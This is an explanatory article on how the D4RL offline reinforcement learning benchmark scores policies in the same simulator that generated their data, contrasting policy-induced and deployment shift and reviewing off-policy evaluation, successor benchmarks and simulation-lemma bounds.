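# Testing offline reinforcement learning in the simulator that made its data: D4RL and its perturbed variants

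## Offline reinforcement learning and how D4RL scores a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. In the usual, online form, the program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has to learn a decision rule entirely from a fixed log of past decisions and their consequences. This is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where a program could learn from the treatment histories of real patients, but letting it experiment on new patients while only partly trained would be unacceptable.

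Researchers compare offline methods mainly on D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), a collection of logs and simulators that a group at UC Berkeley and Google Brain released in 2020. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used offline reinforcement learning benchmark. D4RL tests a finished decision rule in the same simulators that produced its logs. The score therefore measures how well a method copes with limited data about a world that has stayed the same, but not how the decision rule would perform if that world changed.

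### States, actions and logged data

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, the state set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and the action set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the torques at its joints. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and here it represents the simulator's physics. The start distribution $d_0$ determines where an episode begins, $r(s,a)$ is the reward for one step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. When the program receives only partial information about the state, as with camera images, the model also needs a set of observations and a rule for how states produce them.

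A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the decision rule: it assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Running a policy in the environment produces a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and $J(\pi)$ is its expected value under the policy $\pi$. Training algorithms usually maximise the discounted sum, but D4RL's scores use the undiscounted sum.

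An offline learner trains on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded steps, without running its policy during training. Each step has a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever chose those actions, which may be a person, a hand-written controller, a trained network or a mixture. The simplest method, and the usual baseline, is behaviour cloning, which trains a network by supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions.

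Cloning aims only to match the recorded behaviour. To do better, a learner has to estimate what would have happened under actions that nobody took. Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each update to the estimate for one state uses the estimate for the next state, at the action the new policy would choose there. If the dataset has no example of that action, the neural network has to extrapolate, and some of its estimates come out too high. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so overestimates influence it more than underestimates do. An online learner would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't do this, and further updates pass the error back to earlier states. The usual remedy is pessimism, or assigning low value to actions or states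 that the dataset covers poorly. Some methods achieve much the same effect by keeping the policy close to $\pi_\beta$; others lower the values directly or subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this conservatism as the dominant design principle of the field. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) points out that too much pessimism limits how good a policy the learner can extract from the data.

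### From a dataset to a score

Each D4RL task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator. The researcher trains a policy on the dataset without using the simulator. In *D4RL* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Fu, Nachum and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 updates and repeated the training with three random seeds. To test the trained policy, the researcher loads it into the simulator, which draws a start state. The policy then acts until the episode ends, when the robot falls over or time runs out. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes the same step in current work, with each policy tested in the simulator that corresponds to its dataset.

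The number of test episodes varies from paper to paper. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows an earlier convention of 10 episodes for the locomotion tasks and 100 for the others, while *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses 50 episodes per task for each of five training seeds. Researchers also have to choose which point in training to report, and *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) describes reporting performance at the last epoch as standard practice on D4RL.

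The average return over the test episodes is an estimate of $J(\pi)$. Raw returns differ wildly between robots, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\,\frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

$J_{\text{random}}$ is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. $J_{\text{expert}}$ is the return of a reference expert for that environment.

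For Hopper the two reference returns are −20.27 and 3234.3, the values that appear in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) among many other papers. Fu and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning policy on the dataset hopper-medium, which holds a million steps from a policy whose own training they had stopped early. The clone earned an average return of 923.5. Its score is

$$100 \times \frac{923.5 + 20.27}{3234.3 + 20.27} = 100 \times \frac{943.77}{3254.57} \approx 29.0.$$

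On hopper-medium-expert, where half the data comes from an expert, cloning earned a return of 3621.2, which normalizes to a score of 111.9. The two scores are directly comparable because, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, all datasets from one environment share the same reference returns. A score above 100 means only that the policy beat the reference agent. One point equals about 33 units of return for Hopper and about 124 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, so a five-point gain represents quite different amounts of raw reward in the two environments.

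### The tasks and where their data comes from

The D4RL benchmark has more than 40 tasks in seven domains, according to Fu's blog post *D4RL* (2020). The behaviour policies and the meaning of a score of 100 both differ a good deal between domains.

| Domain | What the policy controls | Source of the data | What 100 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | a ball in a flat maze | a planner picks waypoints towards random goals and a simple controller follows them | the return of that controller |
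| AntMaze | a four-legged robot in the same mazes | the same planner, steering a trained walking policy | an estimate of the maximum |
| Gym-MuJoCo | the locomotion robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d | untrained, half-trained and expert policies, and mixtures | an agent trained online with soft actor-critic |
| Adroit | a robotic hand with a hammer, door, pen or ball | human demonstrations, an expert policy, and a clone of the demonstrations | a clone of human demonstrations, improved by reinforcement learning |
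| FrankaKitchen | a robot arm among a microwave, kettle and cabinets | human demonstrations | an estimate of the maximum |
| Flow | automated cars in simulated traffic | a hand-designed model of human driving, or random accelerations | the return of the hand-designed controller |
| CARLA | a car, from small camera images | hand-written driving controllers | an estimate of the maximum |

In AntMaze the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the score amounts to the percentage of successful episodes. In Flow the hand-designed controller is a low standard, since one method in the original comparison scored 196.4 on the highway-merge task.

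The locomotion datasets are used the most, and their names appear in nearly every result table. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a half-trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything the learner recorded on its way to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. Before D4RL, most offline work relied on data like this, from agents being trained online. Fu and colleagues thought it unrepresentative of real logs, so they added data from people, scripts and planners. They also varied the amount of data. The largest Maze2D dataset has four million steps, while a human-demonstration dataset for the Adroit hand has only 25 trajectories, and the kitchen dataset in which the robot performs the full task in order has 3,680 steps.

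Several tasks require what Fu and colleagues call stitching. If the log contains one trip from A to B and another from B to C, a good learner should be able to get from A to C. The "mixed" kitchen dataset requires the most stitching, since none of its trajectories completes the whole task and the policy has to assemble it from parts.

The collection has changed since 2020. A later release of the locomotion data, labeled v2, corrected Hopper's performance, so the scores in the worked example, which come from the original datasets, cannot be compared directly with v2 results. The Farama Foundation, which took over maintenance, dropped Flow because hardly anyone had used it and moved the datasets to a new library, Minari. The library's overview page, Farama Foundation's *D4RL*, notes that some datasets were regenerated on the same principles and are not identical to the originals.

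### Which tasks to tune on

Every method's results depend heavily on its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the strength of the pessimism. Earlier researchers had chosen these settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which someone with only a log cannot do. Fu and colleagues argued that this practice led to over-optimistic expectations. They recommended tuning on one group of tasks and reporting results on another without further tuning. For locomotion, the tuning tasks are HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the held-out tasks are Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For the Adroit hand, the tuning tasks are the pen and the door, and the held-out tasks are the hammer and relocating the ball. For the mazes, the held-out tasks are separate "eval" versions of each layout.

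The advice is incomplete. The published split covers four of the seven domains, and the paper's inventory of datasets lists neither the Ant locomotion data nor the "eval" mazes. Nothing enforces the advice, and Prudencio and colleagues describe D4RL as imposing no particular evaluation protocol. Tuning on the test scores makes published comparisons harder to interpret. The split guards against settings that suit only the tuning tasks, but even a researcher who followed it exactly would test each policy for a held-out task in the simulator that produced its training data. For example, a policy trained on Hopper's log would still be tested in the same version of Hopper that produced the log.

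### Policy-induced shift and deployment shift

In papers on offline reinforcement learning, "distributional shift" usually means policy-induced shift, the difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those that the new policy produces. Some of this shift is unavoidable. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, a policy that improves on the behaviour policy has to act differently, and so it will visit different states. Deployment shift is a difference between the environment that generated the data and the one in which the policy has to work, such as a heavier robot, a noisy sensor, a weaker motor, an unfamiliar starting position or a wall in a new place. Frequent mentions of distributional shift in these papers therefore don't mean that D4RL measures robustness to such changes.

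The trajectory formula shows how the two come apart. Suppose the behaviour policy depends only on the current state, and compare the probability of a trajectory under the new policy with its probability under the old one. In an unchanged environment the start distribution and the physics appear in both and cancel:

$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}.$$

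What remains is policy-induced shift. If the policy instead runs in an environment with start distribution $d_0'$ and transition function $T'$, the ratio acquires a second part:

$$\frac{d_0'(s_0)}{d_0(s_0)}\prod_t \frac{T'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

In a standard locomotion test on D4RL, this second part equals 1 for every trajectory, so the score cannot depend on how the policy handles cases where it differs from 1. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction in words, classing a policy's visits to regions with little data as a data-coverage problem when the dynamics have not changed. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) also treats the mismatch between policies and the change in dynamics as separate sources of lost return.

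Policy-induced shift is a serious difficulty on its own. Levine and colleagues illustrate it with a cloned policy whose dataset gives the optimal action in every recorded state, and which errs with only a small probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best general upper bound on its expected number of mistakes still grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can carry the policy into states unlike any in the data, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the learner could also collect correct actions for the states its own policy visits, the bound would improve to $H\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant factor.

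D4RL exposes this weakness. Soft actor-critic is a strong online algorithm with no built-in pessimism about missing data, and Fu and colleagues ran it offline on the halfcheetah-medium dataset. It scored −4.3, worse than random actions. On the same data, behaviour cloning scored 36.1 and BEAR, a method that constrains the policy to the dataset, scored 41.7. Fu and colleagues tested all three policies under the same physics that produced the data, so a change in the environment cannot explain the gap.

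The physics stays the same between the data and the test, including the robot's mass, the friction of the ground and the strength of the motors. The meaning of each observation and action, the walls of a maze, the time limit and, for locomotion, the distribution of start states also stay the same. Minari records one specification for the environment that produced a dataset and another for the environment meant for evaluation. In Farama Foundation's *Large-Play*, the page for one of the AntMaze datasets, the two match on every entry, including the cell-by-cell map of the maze. D4RL's environments also don't change over time, as real machinery does when a sensor fails or a pump wears out. Prudencio and colleagues consider that omission harmful because most authors test only on D4RL.

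The maze tasks are a partial exception. In the Maze2D data, a ball travels to one random goal after another, but at test it must reach a single fixed goal. The successor to Maze2D keeps this arrangement, according to the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) reports that the ball's starting position at test is random. The AntMaze datasets labeled "diverse" use random starts and goals, and those labeled "play" draw them from hand-picked places. At test, the robot always starts from the same position and the goal lies in a small fixed region in one corner, according to *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning* (2023).

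So a policy may have to follow a route that no single logged trajectory took. The robot's body, the floor and the walls are unchanged, though, and Fu and colleagues checked that the logged trajectories pass through each corridor of the large maze several times, so the difficulty lies in stitching known pieces together. The fixed goal can even make the test easier. *Planning Transformer* (2024) reports better results with the standard top-right goal than with random goals, because its simulated ant had a bias towards that corner, but it keeps the standard goal for consistency with other work.

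## Why benchmark designers score in the simulator that made the data

Fu and colleagues, who designed D4RL, call real-world evaluation the ideal and describe their simulators as a "compromise". Testing a new policy from a log is difficult because the log records outcomes only for the actions somebody took. A researcher can grade an image classifier on stored, labelled photographs because the correct labels don't depend on the classifier. But a new policy chooses different actions from those in the log and reaches different states, so the log doesn't contain its return.

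A researcher with real data could test the new policy directly on the real system, but other groups can rarely repeat the test. Fu and colleagues note that earlier successes in robotics, recommendation and dialogue relied on private systems or expensive human labelling for evaluation. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's return from the logged data alone. Fu and colleagues judged it not yet reliable enough, and gave a 2017 contest run by the advertising company Criteo as their example. They chose simulators already widely used for online reinforcement learning, and accepted that this restricted the choice of tasks. For instance, simulators of recommender systems existed but relied on "stylized" models of users that few people had tested.

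### Estimating a return from the log

The oldest form of off-policy evaluation reweights the recorded outcomes. Suppose an advertising system shows product $y_i$ to visitor $x_i$ with probability $\pi_\beta(y_i|x_i)$ and records a click as $\delta_i = 1$. To estimate the click rate of a new policy $\pi$, the researcher gives each record a weight $w_i$ and averages the weighted clicks over all $N$ records:

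$$w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_\beta(y_i|x_i)}, \qquad \text{estimated click rate} = \frac{w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_N\delta_N}{N}.$$

If the new policy would show a product three times as often as the old one did, each click on that product counts three times. The estimate is correct on average if the system logged its probabilities accurately and gave every product the new policy might choose some chance of being shown. But it can be very noisy. If the old policy showed a product once in a thousand visits and the new one would always show it, a single click counts a thousand times, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that click occurred.

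Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, measured the effect on 103 million Criteo advertisements, each with one to six product slots. An advertisement's probability under the logging policy is the product of its slots' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as slots are added. The average inverse probability, $1/\pi_\beta$, was about 12 for one slot and 3.5 billion for six. They estimated click rates for policies that mixed the logging policy with random choice. With one slot, the estimate for the logging policy itself was 53.6 clicks per 10,000 displays, with a 99% margin of 0.13. For purely random choice it was 48.0 with a margin of 6.3, even though the log held 21 million one-slot displays. With two slots, the margin for random choice grew to 10.6. With three or more, even the margins were unreliable for policies far from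 the logging policy, and Lefortier and colleagues compared learning methods only on one-slot advertisements.

The contest used the same kind of estimate on a test set of 7 million displays. The winner's report, *Approaching the Ad Placement Problem with Online Linear Classification* (Grigorev, 2017), lists the top four scores as 55.6, 54.6, 54.3 and 54.1, with standard deviations of 4.1, 1.9, 1.6 and 3.0. Fu and colleagues add that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Grigorev gives no baseline score, so the report confirms only that the leaders were very close. An important last step in the winning entry was to adjust the model's output so that the top-ranked product received most of the probability, because the metric gave higher scores to confident hits. This tends to move a policy further from the logging policy and so makes the estimate noisier, which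 may be why the winning entry had the largest standard deviation among the top five.

For a robot, the weight is the product of $\pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)$ over all the steps in a trajectory, the same ratio that describes policy-induced shift. Suppose the two policies differ only slightly, with the behaviour policy picking between two actions with equal probability and the new policy picking them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At each step the ratio is 1.2 or 0.8. Its average is 1 and the average of its square is 1.04, so over $H$ steps the variance of the weight is $1.04^H - 1$. That is 0.04 for one step, about 50 for 100 steps and about $10^{17}$ for 1,000 steps. Nearly all the logged trajectories then have weights close to zero, and a tiny number determine the estimate.

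Other estimators avoid the long product. Fitted Q evaluation trains a value function for the policy under test. Model-based evaluation uses the log to learn an approximate simulator, then runs the policy in it. Both usually have lower variance, but they have to extrapolate to actions missing from the log, the same source of error that makes offline training difficult.

A year after D4RL, several of its designers tested such estimators in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021). They assembled between 10 and 96 policies for each task, found each policy's true return by running it in the simulator for at least 1,000 episodes, and compared the true ranking with each estimator's ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, was 0.69 on tasks from RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark from 2020. The logs for those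 tasks covered many states and actions, and the policies had been trained on the same logs. The correlation was 0.25 on D4RL's tasks, where the logs were narrower and the policies were trained separately. No estimator did well across all the tasks, which supports the decision not to use one for D4RL's scores.

Better off-policy estimators would still have revealed little about deployment shift, because they estimate the return in the environment that produced the log. The physics cancels out of the trajectory weight only because it is the same for the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated. Fu and colleagues turned down both off-policy evaluation and trials on a real system, and only the trials could have tested a policy in an environment that had changed since the data was collected.

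### The case for a fixed simulator

Keeping the environment fixed makes a bad score easier to interpret. If the ground's friction had also changed, soft actor-critic's failure on halfcheetah-medium would have had two possible causes. Researchers can also measure return in a simulator as precisely as they want. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues ran each policy until the error bar on its return was small enough. Any group with the software can repeat the test.

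Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of this approach in *OGBench*, a newer benchmark. They accept that testing algorithms on real problems is important, but consider controlled analysis at least as important for research on algorithms. They chose synthetic data over human recordings because they can regenerate it and vary its properties, for example by adding noise to the actions. They point out that influential algorithms, including conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method, began in simulators. They also kept computing requirements low so that small laboratories could take part. Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *D5RL*, call real data the "gold standard" in realism, but say that testing policies trained on it would require physical robots or a way to bridge the gap to simulation. Either would slow algorithm development.

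These are good reasons to use a simulator, but weaker reasons to use only the one that made the data. A researcher can double a simulated robot's mass, run the same policy for a thousand episodes and publish the settings. The result is as precise and repeatable as the original score, and the difference between the two scores isolates the effect of the extra mass. Keeping the simulator unchanged does spare researchers from deciding which changes to test and how large to make them. Testing on a heavier robot may also be unfair to the method, because a log from the original robot may contain no information about how a heavier one moves. A low score might then reflect the data more than the method.

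### NeoRL and validation before deployment

The best-developed objection to D4RL's procedure is that it skips validation. A company with only a log may train dozens of policies, using different methods and settings, but can risk running only one or two. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeoRL* that the company must therefore validate a policy before running it, and that earlier benchmarks skip this step by sending trained policies straight to the simulator. They also object to D4RL's advice to tune on one task and report results on another, because it requires a second environment similar to the first. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in the preprint of *NeoRL* that anyone who had a cheap simulator with similar dynamics would do better to train a policy in it.

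NeoRL has 52 tasks in seven domains: three locomotion robots and simulations of industrial control, stock trading, energy storage in buildings and sales promotion. Operators of real systems experiment very little, so NeoRL takes most of its data from policies that add randomness to only a fifth of their actions. For most tasks, three policies of similar skill produced the training data, and a fourth produced a validation dataset a tenth of the size. A researcher trains many policies, uses off-policy evaluation on the validation data to choose one, and only then runs it in the simulator.

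Qin and colleagues first chose each method's settings in the simulator, running 1,000 episodes for each candidate, to show each method at its best. Even so, six offline methods failed to beat behaviour cloning in 152 of 312 comparisons. Only CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data doesn't support, was significantly better than cloning overall. They then repeated the selection with two off-policy estimators instead. The table gives average ranks among ten competitors (lower is better). The "existing policy" is the one that generated the data, with its added randomness removed.

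| How the researchers chose among trained policies | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Existing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running them in the simulator | 2.19 | 5.04 | 4.88 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4.35 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

Without the simulator to guide the choice, CQL fell behind both cloning and the policy already in use. The preprint also reports that fitted Q evaluation's rankings of candidate policies on nine Walker2d datasets had an average correlation of −0.005 with the true rankings. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the policy it ranked first scored 0.09 on average, while a policy picked at random would have scored 0.43.

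Qin and colleagues also suspect that D4RL's data makes offline methods look better than they are because it contains so much exploration. On the medium-quality Hopper data, CQL improved on the behaviour policy by 54.6 points in D4RL and by 22.5 in NeoRL, and the gain was larger in D4RL for 10 of the 12 pairs they compared. The comparison isn't controlled, because they took the D4RL figures from earlier papers and different policies generated the two sets of data.

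NeoRL makes a strong case that choosing settings in the simulator produces scores that overstate what someone with only a log could achieve. Its results also support the original decision to avoid off-policy evaluation, since estimators that pick policies this badly could hardly provide a benchmark's final score. But NeoRL keeps train-equals-test evaluation, and Qin and colleagues say that they follow D4RL in using simulators for both data collection and evaluation. Their validation step guards against choosing a policy that does badly in the environment that produced the log, but a policy could pass it and still fail on a heavier robot.

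### D5RL and OGBench

Rafailov and colleagues built D5RL because scores on D4RL were approaching their ceiling and its locomotion robots were "fictional" bodies. Their tasks use models of three commercial robots, a four-legged A1 and two arms, and the arms must work from camera images. The benchmark also scores policies after further training in the simulator. One task takes place in a kitchen where the objects, textures, lighting and camera angles change from episode to episode. People recorded the training data in the same randomised kitchen, so the data already contains the kind of variation the policy will meet, and the task doesn't test deployment shift. Two locomotion tasks require walking speeds that the data doesn't include, which changes the goal but not the robot or the ground.

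D5RL's hiking task changes the environment between training and testing. The data shows the A1 robot on flat ground, while the test course has random bumps and slopes. On a scale where the best results are close to 1, behaviour cloning scored 0.956 and implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids evaluating actions outside the data, scored 0.935. CQL scored 0.0, and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to an online algorithm, scored 0.003.

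The published results don't show how much of the last two methods' failure came from the bumps, because they include no score for the hiking policies on flat ground. CQL also scored only 0.068 on the benchmark's ordinary walking task. TD3+BC scored 0.549 there, but it had learned from a different dataset. Further training online raised TD3+BC's score on the hiking task to 0.938, so the robot and the algorithm could handle the course well.

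OGBench, which has 85 datasets, changes the goals but keeps the world the same. Each task has five start-goal pairs, and both the start and the goal shift slightly at random in every episode. In some mazes the logged trajectories cover at most four cells, and a policy may have to join up to eight of them. In another task, a robot arm presses buttons on a grid with up to 16.8 million possible configurations, so it will often face one that is missing from the data. In all these tests the walls, the robot and the buttons behave as they did during data collection. One maze has teleporters that send the robot to a random exit, sometimes a dead end. Because the teleporters work the same way in the data and in the test, this maze tests how a method handles randomness but not how it handles a change in the simulator.

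Park and colleagues designed OGBench for policies that can pursue many goals, but they also supply 410 single-goal tasks for standard offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, runs all its experiments on these tasks, including 50 that it describes as common in earlier studies. Researchers who move from D4RL to OGBench get harder problems but learn no more about how policies perform when the physics changes.

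### Minari and changes in simulator software

In November 2026, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues called D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark" in *Minari*. The Minari library, which now holds D4RL's datasets, makes it easier to test a policy in exactly the environment that generated its training data. Each dataset can include a specification of its environment, the random seeds and the required software versions. A single command, `recover_environment()`, rebuilds that environment, and the library checks the installed software against the recorded versions.

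Younis and colleagues treat an accidental mismatch between the environment that generated the data and the one used for scoring as a failure of reproducibility. A different time limit, a missing piece of wrapper code, or a new version of the simulator is enough to make scores incomparable. Nobody could detect the mismatch from the recorded states and actions alone.

A new simulator version can alter a trajectory even when the robot's mass, shape and motors are the same. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind most D4RL tasks, computes the forces on the robot, advances its motion by a small time step and repeats. Two versions may round numbers differently or resolve a contact with the floor in a slightly different way. The policy then receives a slightly different state and chooses a slightly different action, which adds to the discrepancy. If each version change introduces an error $\epsilon$ per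 step, and the motion multiplies any existing error by $L$, the total after $H$ steps is roughly

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $L = 1.05$, the discrepancy after 200 steps is about 0.35, roughly 350,000 times the single-step error. Contacts can increase it further, because a foot that lands one step later receives a different push from the floor. The average return may still barely change if the policy recovers well from small disturbances, but it is more likely to change if the policy is always close to falling.

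D4RL's original datasets depend on versions of MuJoCo and Gym (the standard interface to the environments) that nobody maintains any more. A researcher who trains on the old files and tests in current software introduces a small, unmeasured deployment shift. Younis and colleagues therefore regenerated the maze, hand and kitchen tasks on maintained software. Some results hardly changed. For example, implicit Q-learning scored 87.7 on the smallest AntMaze task, against a published 87.5. Behaviour cloning and AWAC, a method that imitates the more promising actions in the data, scored higher than on the original AntMaze data, especially in the large mazes. Younis and colleagues attribute the difference to a different maze implementation and new runs of the planner. Because the data and the simulator changed together, these figures don't isolate the effect of the software version.

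Younis and colleagues intend Minari's separate evaluation environment for cases such as a dataset with random goals and a test with a fixed one, but it could also be a Hopper with a heavier torso or a maze with a moved wall. Exact records of the original environment would be just as useful for that kind of test, because a researcher who can't rebuild the original can't separate the effect of a deliberate change from that of an accidental one.

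## What theory says about carrying a score over to a changed environment

A D4RL score estimates a policy's return in the nominal environment, the simulator with the settings that generated the data. The policy's return may be lower in a slightly different environment. Theory gives a bound on this drop, but the bound is very loose unless it uses information about the change that isn't in the dataset.

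### The simulation lemma

The standard result, the simulation lemma introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002, bounds how much a fixed policy's return can differ between two environments with the same rewards. Here each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible discounted return is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. For every state and action, the two distributions over the next state, $T$ and $T'$, differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If a step always succeeds in one environment and fails 1% of the time in the other, the distance is 0.01.

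Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be the policy's expected returns from state $s$ in the two environments, and let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between them in any state. Each return equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V(s) - V'(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{T'}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T'}[V(s') - V'(s')].$$

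The first bracket averages the same values with different probabilities. At worst, $\epsilon$ of the probability moves from a state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ to a state worth 0, which changes the average by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. So

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

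With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 99. For a policy with a perfect return of 100 in the nominal environment, the lemma guarantees a return of only 1 in the changed one.

The classical proof overcounts, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. It adds a fresh error of $\epsilon$ at every step, even after the errors add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. Their bound is

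$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

or about 49.7 with the same numbers. No smaller bound can hold in general, because they construct two environments that reach it. In one, the policy earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a probability $\epsilon$ of dropping into a state that pays nothing from then on. A robot that falls once in a hundred steps on average, and can't get up, fits this description. D4RL's scores don't discount later rewards, so they can suffer more. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the same robot's expected return would drop from 1,000 to about 100.

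Total variation is also a poor measure of change for D4RL's locomotion robots. MuJoCo computes a single next state from each state and action, and a slightly heavier torso changes that next state slightly. The total variation between two deterministic outcomes is 1 if they differ at all, so the lemma then guarantees nothing. For continuous states, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are.

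With a distance of that kind, much depends on whether the robot's motion amplifies small errors. In the earlier example of two simulator versions, an error of $10^{-6}$ per step grew to 0.35 after 200 steps because the motion multiplied existing errors by 1.05 at each step. If it multiplied them by 0.95, the total would never exceed $2 \times 10^{-5}$. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a robot that positions an ultrasound probe, a mismatch with the simulator leaves a bounded residual error if feedback shrinks the robot's errors on average near the target.

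### When the loss is much smaller

The worst case requires a change that affects every state the policy visits and always does as much harm as possible. An exact formula for the difference in return shows how far a real change may fall short of that. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) derives it for costs, and the algebra is the same for rewards:

$$J'(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_s \big(d_0'(s) - d_0(s)\big)V'(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big],$$

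$$\delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(T'(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a)\big)V'(s').$$

Here $J$ and $J'$ are the discounted returns in the nominal and the changed environment, and $d_\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state and action in the nominal environment. The first sum is the effect of different start states. The second term averages $\delta$ over the steps the policy takes, where $\delta$ is the gain or loss from one step under the new physics.

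A change adds nothing to this average if it affects a part of the maze that the policy never enters, or if it replaces one next state with another of equal value. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which is hard to predict but irrelevant to the task. Some changes help, and their gains can offset losses elsewhere.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest total variation with its average over the states and actions the policy visits, but with a constant twice as large. Suppose $T$ and $T'$ differ by 0.01, but only in situations that take up 1% of the policy's time. The average is then 0.0001, and the bound is about 2 points out of 100.

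A small average difference is reassuring only if the average is taken over the states the policy visits. As Dann and colleagues point out, a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy visits repeatedly. The exact formula also requires $T'$ and $V'$, which are not available to someone with only a log and a nominal simulator. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much return policies lose in practice when the physics changes.

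### How a small change can reverse a ranking

Researchers mostly use benchmark scores to compare methods, and the order of two policies can change even when neither loses much return. Their returns may move in opposite directions, so the lemma guarantees their order only if the returns differ by more than twice the bound.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route beside a drop or by a long route away from it. In the nominal environment the robot never falls, and the short route returns 90 while the long one returns 86. In the changed environment, each of the short route's 10 steps fails with probability $p$, and a failed episode returns 0. The long route is as safe as before. The short route is now worth

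$$90(1-p)^{10}.$$

This falls below 86 once $p$ exceeds about 0.45%. At 1% the short route is worth about 81, and at 5% about 54. If the short route had 100 exposed steps instead of 10, a failure rate of about one step in 2,200 would reverse the ranking.

The nominal scores are correct. The short route is 4 points better in the nominal environment, and running thousands more test episodes would only measure that advantage more precisely. A method that learned to keep away from the drop would therefore rank lower on the benchmark.

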